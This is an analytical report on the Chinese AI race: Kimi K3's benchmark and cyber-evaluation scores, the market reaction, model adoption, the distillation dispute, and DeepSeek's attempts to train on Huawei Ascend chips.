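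The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models completed it in six and seven. These results show a wide gap in one field, but they are weaker evidence about K3 in general, and the testers called them preliminary. The simulated network also had no defenders, so K3's one success is little evidence that it could breach a well-protected company.

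K3 did better in a later evaluation. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security firm Irregular tested it on CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking tasks on which every publicly tested model had scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed American models began to solve some of the tasks in early 2026, and K3 solved some in Irregular's test. This again suggests a lag of around half a year, which is shorter than the ExploitBench scores might suggest.

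The claim that China had caught up did not last long. A few days after K3 came out, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which went to the top of the Artificial Analysis index.

Mowshowitz also noted that K3's preliminary score on Epoch's index fell exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, similarly said that K3 was about where one would expect on the curve, so it was no repeat of R1. Both meant this as a reason for calm, but it also counts heavily against the idea that DeepSeek was an exception, because a different company with different owners had built the next model on the trend line. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported that Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence drew the same conclusion about Zhipu, telling clients that Kimi's arrival "highlights that Zhipu's success was not a one-off".

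Moonshot and other Chinese developers got close to the frontier without a hedge fund like the one that paid for DeepSeek, although having a patient owner with a trading fortune may have helped DeepSeek get there first. After K3, Moonshot was reportedly planning to list in Hong Kong at a valuation of about $30 billion. Zhipu and MiniMax, a third start-up, already had publicly traded shares, and Alibaba pays for its Qwen models out of a much larger business.

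### The market reaction in July 2026

Share prices fell about as much when K3 was released as they did in January 2025, but different companies lost the most. Taboga compares closing prices at the start and end of two short periods.

| | 24–27 January 2025 (R1) | 15–17 July 2026 (K3) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
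| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Xiaomi | +0.7% | +3.9% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | not listed | −35.1% |

Unlike R1, K3 came with no claim about cheap training. In Taboga's reading, investors learned from it that one more company could sell a near-frontier model at near-frontier prices. That hurts firms whose main business is selling such models. Before K3, Zhipu had the best open-weight model, and MiniMax had the only one that accepted both images and video. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop models, but they can earn money from them through their own shops, apps, cloud services or phones, and their shares barely fell or rose.

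As with R1, Taboga does not claim that K3 caused the falls. In July 2026 investors were also reacting to earnings reports and marking down semiconductor shares generally, and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. Any of these could have added to K3's effect or masked part of it, so Taboga does not treat the falls even as upper limits on that effect. The S&P 500's identical 1.5% figure in the two windows is probably a coincidence.

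The losses among Chinese companies are harder to attribute to a war or a sell-off in chip stocks, because neither would have singled out Zhipu and spared Xiaomi. The table cannot show whether investors treated Chinese start-ups differently in 2025, because neither Zhipu nor MiniMax was publicly traded then. It does show that by July 2026 China had other valuable AI developers, and that a domestic rival could wipe out a third of their market value in two days.

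### Which Chinese models people use

Use of Chinese models had spread well beyond DeepSeek before K3 was released. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between hundreds of models, the five most used in mid-July 2026 came from five Chinese companies: Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu (Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026)). Taboga estimates that closed models from the four leading American laboratories fell from 64% of the site's traffic in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026. Their traffic still grew almost fortyfold, because the total rose from 0.53 trillion to 58 trillion tokens a week. OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around on price, so it exaggerates the popularity of cheap models, and the spread across five companies is more informative than their ranking.

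Scientists who use open-weight models choose Alibaba's Qwen far more often than DeepSeek. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million research articles for the language models that researchers had used, excluding models they only mentioned. Papers that use only one family of models are the most informative, since the researchers were choosing a tool rather than comparing several. In the first half of 2026 there were 16,125 such papers, of which 3,544 used Qwen and 482 used DeepSeek. Among those that used an open-weight model, Qwen's share was 49.9% and DeepSeek's was about 7%.

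These adoption figures reflect convenience as much as quality, so they can show that several Chinese model families are useful but are a poor guide to which is the most capable. Alibaba publishes Qwen in many sizes, some small enough for a university laboratory to run, whereas DeepSeek's main models need a rack of expensive chips. Moonshot's Kimi appeared in only 19 of the papers, although CAISI had rated one of its models China's best.

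Much of the adoption is also domestic. After adjusting for field and date, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of single-family papers with a Chinese institution among their affiliations used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. However, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues report in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) that researchers in the United States and China engage with Chinese models at broadly comparable rates. Differences in what the two studies measure probably explain much of the disagreement. Testing Qwen alongside nine other models is a form of engagement, but it is not the same as choosing Qwen as a research instrument. Jin and colleagues also found almost no references to Chinese models in US patents. They suspect that American companies use the models more than they are willing to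 disclose in patent filings, which is plausible but hard to check.

*Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, from October 2026, provides a limited but direct comparison of quality. In one part of this security benchmark, a model has to find a published report that describes a given kind of cyberattack. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.96, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B 0.93, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 0.90 and Kimi K3 0.86. Finding the right document is much easier than building an exploit, so the scores are little evidence of how the models compare at the frontier. But on ordinary work of this kind, models from three Chinese companies other than DeepSeek came close to a leading American model.

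### Did the others build on DeepSeek's work?

DeepSeek could still be an exception despite its rivals' success, because Moonshot and Zhipu may have mostly followed the methods it published. If so, their models would show how much other developers gained from one unusual company's openness, and would not be independent evidence about Chinese AI.

Some borrowing is almost certain, since other developers can use published methods. Like V3, K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, and it uses 16 of its 896 expert sub-networks at a time. But Moonshot has also changed a good deal. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, describes two new components, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals, which alter how information passes along a text and between the model's layers. Moonshot says that these changes, together with better data and training recipes, get about 2.5 times as much out of a given amount of computing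 as Kimi K2 did. Nobody outside the company has confirmed that figure. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Moonshot had already departed from common practice by building K2 Thinking to work with four-bit numbers, which makes it cheaper to run.

DeepSeek's papers were also available to everyone, including Mistral in France and Meta in the United States, which both make open-weight models. Dunivin found that researchers used both companies' models less in 2026 than in 2025. Besides the papers, a company evidently needed engineers who could apply DeepSeek's methods and improve on them, and several Chinese companies had such engineers.

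Even if DeepSeek's influence was large, it matters more for explaining past progress than for predicting what comes next. DeepSeek may have been exceptional in January 2025 and then become less so by publishing papers that it cannot now withdraw.

### The distillation dispute

The other objection is that Chinese developers copied American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold some 16 million exchanges with its Claude models and training their own systems on the answers. It attributed about 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot and said they concentrated on coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning, the areas in which K3 later had its best reported results. OpenAI had made a similar charge against DeepSeek a year earlier. The White House has since alleged that Moonshot distilled American models to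 build K3 and trained it on banned American chips in Thailand.

According to Taboga, Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that such data went into K3, and the claims are contested and have not been tested in court. DeepSeek's earlier denial does not settle the matter, because it concerned R1 and reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, not Claude. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it competes with the companies it accuses, and its *2028 AI leadership* urges the US government to disrupt distillation and tighten export controls. That interest is a reason to check the evidence, but it does not make the charge false.

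Other signs suggest that K3 learned from Claude. McGuire notes that it often introduces itself as Claude and that its style closely resembles Fable 5's. Text written by Claude is now common on the web, so ordinary training data could produce some of this. K3's weakness at hacking is another possible clue. Fable 5 refuses many hacking requests, so a model trained on its answers would have seen few about hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also raises this explanation. But Moonshot may have left hacking out of K3's training data, or K3 may be worse at hard reasoning than its coding scores suggest.

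McGuire, who wants tougher measures against distillation, says it can replace a significant part of the training process but not all of it. Moonshot still had to pre-train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Fable 5 came out only five weeks before K3, so its answers could at most have shaped the final stages of K3's training. Ball did not think distillation could explain away K3's performance. Mowshowitz thought it was "clearly part of the story" but nowhere near all of it.

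Taboga adds a technical reason for doubt. A model that only imitates has seen the situations its teacher gets into, but not the ones its own mistakes lead to. If it departs from the teacher's path with a small probability ε at each step, the chance of at least one departure over T steps is:

1 − (1 − ε)^T

A model with a 1% error rate per step has an 18% chance of departing from what it copied over 20 steps, and a 63% chance over 100. After that, it has no copied example of how to recover. A model trained by reinforcement learning has practised on its own mistakes and can often recover. Distillation should therefore help most on short benchmark questions and least on long tasks. Irregular found that K3 "recovered from failed approaches" over long hacking sessions more consistently than GLM-5.2 did, which a model trained only by imitation should be bad at. Moonshot could have copied first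 and then done its own reinforcement learning, which is roughly what Mowshowitz believes happened.

Anthropic accused three companies of distillation, so whatever advantage it gives was open to all of them and does not restore DeepSeek's special position. The accusations are relevant to how much of China's progress would continue without American models to learn from. McGuire argues that China has become more dependent on American technology, because the training that companies cannot copy still takes enormous computing power, most of it from American chips.

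## The delayed R2 model and the attempt to train on Huawei chips

In 2025 DeepSeek tried to reduce its dependence on American chips. On 14 August the Financial Times reported that the company had delayed R2, the planned successor to R1, after failing to train it on Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. By December 2026 DeepSeek's models could run on Ascend chips from the day of release, and a Huawei-led team had reported refining one of the models on the chips. But DeepSeek had still not shown that it could train a leading model on them from scratch.

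### The reports of August 2025

Three unnamed people told the Financial Times that Chinese officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips after the release of R1, according to the newspaper's account quoted in insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025). They said DeepSeek then had "persistent technical issues" while training R2 and could not complete a successful training run, even with Huawei engineers on site. The company went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. DeepSeek had hoped to launch R2 in May. *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025) reports that the newspaper gave the chip problems as the main reason for the delay.

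Many outlets repeated the story, but their coverage adds little confirmation. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek R2 model release reportedly held back by faulty Huawei chips* (2025) credited the three sources to Reuters, which had only summarised the Financial Times report. Neither that article nor The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* included a response from DeepSeek or Huawei.

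The accounts also differ on when the official pressure began. SiliconANGLE dates it to April 2025, when the US banned exports to China of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. The Financial Times puts it after R1's release in January. The earlier date is more plausible, because a model due in May would normally be well into training by April.

Huawei's chips may not have been the only cause of the delay. TechRadar's *Chaos at DeepSeek as R2 launch crashes into hardware problems* also mentions slow data labelling, which means preparing and marking up examples for a model to learn from. In June, seven weeks before the Financial Times report, The Information had blamed a shortage of Nvidia's H20 chips. According to TechNode's (2025) summary of that report, the shortage was also affecting R1, which many customers ran on H20s, and Liang was dissatisfied with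 R2's performance. The two chip explanations are compatible, since a company short of Nvidia chips has more reason to try Huawei's. But if Liang thought R2 was not good enough, it might have missed its May target whichever chips DeepSeek used.

### Why training is harder than inference

DeepSeek and Huawei had moved inference to Ascend chips within days. According to a book by Fang Xingdong, a professor at Zhejiang University, cited in Eastmoney's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026), Huawei's leaders decided on 28 January 2025 to host DeepSeek's models. By the second day of the lunar new year, about two days later, the companies were running V3 and R1 on more than 3,000 Ascend chips.

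Inference is easier to move because the work divides into independent pieces. A small group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and answers requests without waiting for other groups. If one group crashes, the operator sends its requests to another.

In training, all the chips work on the same model. Each group processes a different batch of text and calculates how the parameters should change. The chips then exchange and combine these changes and update the model before starting the next step, so one slow or broken chip can hold up all the others. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia chips for a total of 2,788,000 chip-hours, which works out to about eight weeks.

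Even a reliable chip causes many interruptions at that scale:

expected failures = total chip-hours / average hours between failures of one chip

If each chip failed once in five years, a training run the size of V3's would suffer about 64 failures, or roughly one a day. If each chip failed every six months, there would be about 640, or one every two hours. These rates are only illustrative. After a failure, engineers usually restart from the last saved copy of the model, so a cluster with frequent failures spends much of its time repeating work. A failure rate that an inference service could tolerate might therefore ruin a training run.

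Slow links between chips cause a different problem. In a mixture-of-experts model, the chips must constantly send tokens to whichever chips hold the relevant experts and then collect the results. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its technical report on V4, DeepSeek describes a way to do this in the background while the chips calculate. For V4 Pro, the exchange causes no delay as long as

C / B ≤ 6,144

where C is the chip's speed in operations per second and B is the speed of its links in bytes per second. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second therefore needs links that carry about 163 gigabytes a second. With links half as fast, it would spend about half its time in these layers waiting for data. Training adds further traffic, because the chips must also exchange their changes to the parameters.

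Software was the other reported weakness. DeepSeek had spent years tuning its code for Nvidia chips and CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Gaps in CANN, Huawei's equivalent, contributed to R2's trouble, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (2026).

A training run can also fail because of the model. While training V4, DeepSeek saw sudden jumps in the model's error. Going back to an earlier saved copy helped only temporarily, and the company had to change how the model assigned tokens to experts and limit extreme values in its calculations. On unfamiliar hardware, engineers would find it harder to tell whether such a jump came from the chips, the software or the model. So even if DeepSeek's runs failed on Ascend, the chips may not have been the only cause.

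The difficulty also depends on the stage of training. Pre-training builds a model's general abilities from text, 33 trillion tokens of it in V4 Pro's case. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, reason and use tools, usually with far less computing. DeepSeek's figures show that turning V3 into R1 took about 5% of the chip time used for V3. SiliconANGLE and The Decoder report that R2's training runs failed, without specifying the stage. If DeepSeek was building R2 on top of V3, as it had built R1, then it failed on Ascend at the smaller job, which would be more damaging to Huawei than a failure to pre-train a new model.

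### What DeepSeek released instead

In August 2025, Chinese media expected DeepSeek to release R2 within weeks. DeepSeek released V3.1 that month instead, followed by V3.2 in December and a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. V3.1 could answer either directly or after a long chain of reasoning, which had previously required two models, V3 and R1. This removed much of the reason for a separate R series, so the absence of a model called R2 doesn't show that DeepSeek abandoned the work. The 16 months between V3 and V4 are better evidence of a delay.

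DeepSeek still planned to use Chinese chips after the failed runs. *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5* (Goldman, 2025) reported that the company optimised V3.1 for domestic chips that were about to be released. It trained the model with a version of FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits. FP8 uses half the memory of the common 16-bit formats and reduces the data that must move between chips. The Decoder pointed out that the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip at the time, did not support FP8 natively, so DeepSeek was preparing for that chip's successor.

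### Which chips trained V4?

DeepSeek has not disclosed which chips it used to train V4, as The Standard (2026) noted at the launch. In its technical report, DeepSeek describes testing its method for overlapping communication with calculation on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. General inference ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast with the method as it did in strong versions without it. The tests show that DeepSeek had working code for Ascend, but not that it trained V4 on Ascend chips.

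Other details in the report suggest that DeepSeek did most of the training on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek checked its programs against versions written for CUDA, and its account of how it made training reproducible refers to components of Nvidia's processors. It also trained in FP8, which would have been a poor fit for the 910C. None of this rules out a contribution from Huawei's newer Ascend 950.

Hours after V4's release, Huawei said DeepSeek had used Huawei chips for part of the training of V4 Flash, according to Eduardo Baptista of Reuters. Flash is the smaller version of V4, with 284 billion parameters to Pro's 1.6 trillion. Quartz (2026) noted that outsiders did not know how the work was divided between Huawei and Nvidia hardware. PC Gamer reported that an unnamed Trump administration official had earlier claimed that DeepSeek trained V4 in Inner Mongolia on Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips.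 Both claims could be true, since a company can use different chips for different models or different stages of training. But Tom's Hardware went well beyond Huawei's own claim when it wrote that V4 avoided Nvidia's supply chain "entirely by training on domestic Ascend chips".

The evidence on inference is clearer. DeepSeek gave Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers early access to V4 but withheld it from Nvidia and AMD, and Huawei's Ascend systems could run the model the day it came out. But DeepSeek did not have enough of these systems, and it charged up to 12 times as much for Pro as for Flash, citing "constraints in high-end compute capacity". It expected Pro's price to fall sharply once Huawei shipped large numbers of Ascend 950 supernodes, which are groups of closely linked chips, in the second half of 2026.

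### Progress and plans after V4

In June 2026, a team from Huawei and three research institutions in Shenzhen reported that it had post-trained V4 Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, traced the announcement to a social media post by the Shenzhen government. The team updated all 1.6 trillion parameters instead of training only a small added component, as many developers do to avoid the expense. The exercise therefore tested how well the chips could work together.

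Tom's Hardware noted that the announcement left out how long the run took, how efficiently the team used the chips and whether the model improved. DeepSeek had not commented, the outlet added. The run may have been too slow and inefficient for any company to pay to repeat it.

Pre-training the same model would have been a much larger job. The computing required is roughly proportional to the number of parameters a model uses per token multiplied by the number of training tokens. V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, about a third more than V3, and DeepSeek trained it on more than twice as many tokens. It therefore needs about three times as much computing, or about 8.2 million chip-hours on V3's Nvidia chips if DeepSeek used them as efficiently. A thousand such chips would take more than 11 months. In earlier DeepSeek tests, the 910C delivered about 60% of the inference performance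 of Nvidia's H100. If the same ratio held for training, the Shenzhen cluster would need about 19 months.

On 30 September DeepSeek published Ascend versions of the software libraries it had released for Nvidia chips. They include tools for writing chip-level programs, performing the main calculations and passing data between chips. The release is probably the best evidence of progress since R2, because it addresses the software problems directly and anyone can inspect the code, but it does not show that the libraries can keep a large training run going for months.

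DeepSeek's larger plans depend on the Ascend 950DT, a version of the chip that Huawei designed partly for training. Bloomberg reported in September that DeepSeek planned a site with 160,000 of them, which Gerke described in *Huawei Ascend 950DT* as a gigawatt-scale cluster. If each chip failed once in five years, one would fail somewhere in the cluster about every 16 minutes. In October The Information reported that DeepSeek intended to start pre-training its next model on these chips in late 2026.

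Further reports in November identified the model as V5. Li (2026) expected the partnership to extend to full training in 2027, in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) and Eastmoney's article both derive from one Chinese report based on unnamed industry sources, so they are not separate confirmations. That report described pre-training a top Chinese model on domestic chips as an open question.

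*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) predicts that DeepSeek will probably rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028, or even 2027. Shan and Patel argue that each company supplies what the other lacks, since DeepSeek cannot buy enough computing power and Huawei has no leading AI laboratory of its own to prove its chips. Their tests support part of this argument, but they tested only one Ascend 950PR, a different version of the chip from the one planned for V5. The prediction could come true without any pre-training on Ascend if DeepSeek used Huawei's chips for most of its inference.

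Supply may be as serious an obstacle as performance. Shan and Patel found that only a fraction of Huawei's processors and memory stacks meet the intended specification. Huawei therefore sells several grades of the chip and pairs weaker processors with weaker memory. This lets it use parts it would otherwise discard, but the best chips remain scarce.

The shortage of computing power has persisted even though DeepSeek raised $7 billion in its first outside financing, which closed in June 2026. In July Chinese media reported that Liang had told investors about the company's reliance on Nvidia chips and China's persistent lag behind the United States. The reports drew on a transcript that Bloomberg had not verified, according to Fortune (2026). Other Chinese AI companies are also short of computing power. Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers after releasing Kimi K3, and in December MiniMax's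 founder named computing power as the main limit on its M4 model.

### How much the R2 delay proves

The R2 delay could be evidence that export controls work, an early difficulty in a switch to Chinese chips that is now succeeding, or a setback for one company. Later events partly support each explanation.

| Later event | Status | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot matches DeepSeek, November 2025 | Done | One company's setback |
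| V4 runs on Ascend at release, April 2026 | Done | Successful switch, for inference only |
| V4 Pro's high price and limited capacity, April 2026 | Acknowledged by DeepSeek | Export controls work |
| Post-training on Ascend, June 2026 | Announced without performance data | Successful switch, weakly |
| Ascend software libraries, September 2026 | Done, with public code | Successful switch |
| MiniMax's founder cites computing power, December 2026 | Stated by the founder | Export controls work |
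| 160,000-chip site and V5 pre-training | Planned, according to unnamed sources | None yet |

Press coverage of DeepSeek's work with Huawei chips changed more than the evidence did. In August 2025, Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) treated R2's delay as a sign of the limits of Chinese processors. Eight months later, Reuters' *DeepSeek's new AI model V4 adapted to run on Huawei chips* (2026) presented V4 as a sign of China's growing self-sufficiency, and shares in the Chinese chipmaker SMIC rose 10%. But V4 mainly demonstrated inference on Huawei's Ascend chips, which DeepSeek was already doing when R2 stalled. Supporting Ascend on the day of release was an improvement, but it did not settle the doubts about training on those chips.

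The evidence that export controls held DeepSeek back is stronger for the shortages of 2026 than for R2's delay. DeepSeek still had Nvidia chips to go back to, and the Financial Times reported that it tried Huawei's Ascend chips because Chinese officials encouraged it to. The US allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 to resume in July 2025, but by mid-August Beijing was asking companies to justify their orders. Part of the delay therefore came from the Chinese government's push for independence from American chips, for which it was willing to accept setbacks. American controls had given it a strong reason to seek that independence, since any company that relied on Nvidia could lose its supply at short notice.

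The controls could also slow Chinese developers now and strengthen Huawei later. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, warned shortly before V4's release that it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek launched on Huawei first. Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, so he had a commercial reason to say this. But DeepSeek's decisions to give Huawei early access and later to write software for its chips are the kind of shift he was warning about.

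Moonshot's progress shows that R2's delay was a setback for DeepSeek, not for Chinese AI as a whole. It does not show that Moonshot could have trained its models on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek struggled to do so even though it was unusually good at getting more out of limited hardware and had Huawei's engineers on site, so most other Chinese developers would probably have struggled too.

In 2025 Ritwik Gupta, who studies AI at Berkeley, said in the Financial Times that it was "a matter of time" before developers trained leading models on Huawei chips. V5 could be the first clear test of that prediction. If DeepSeek pre-trains it on Ascend and it performs close to the best American models, the R2 failure will look like an early setback in the switch, but if DeepSeek returns to Nvidia again, the problems of 2025 will look much more lasting.
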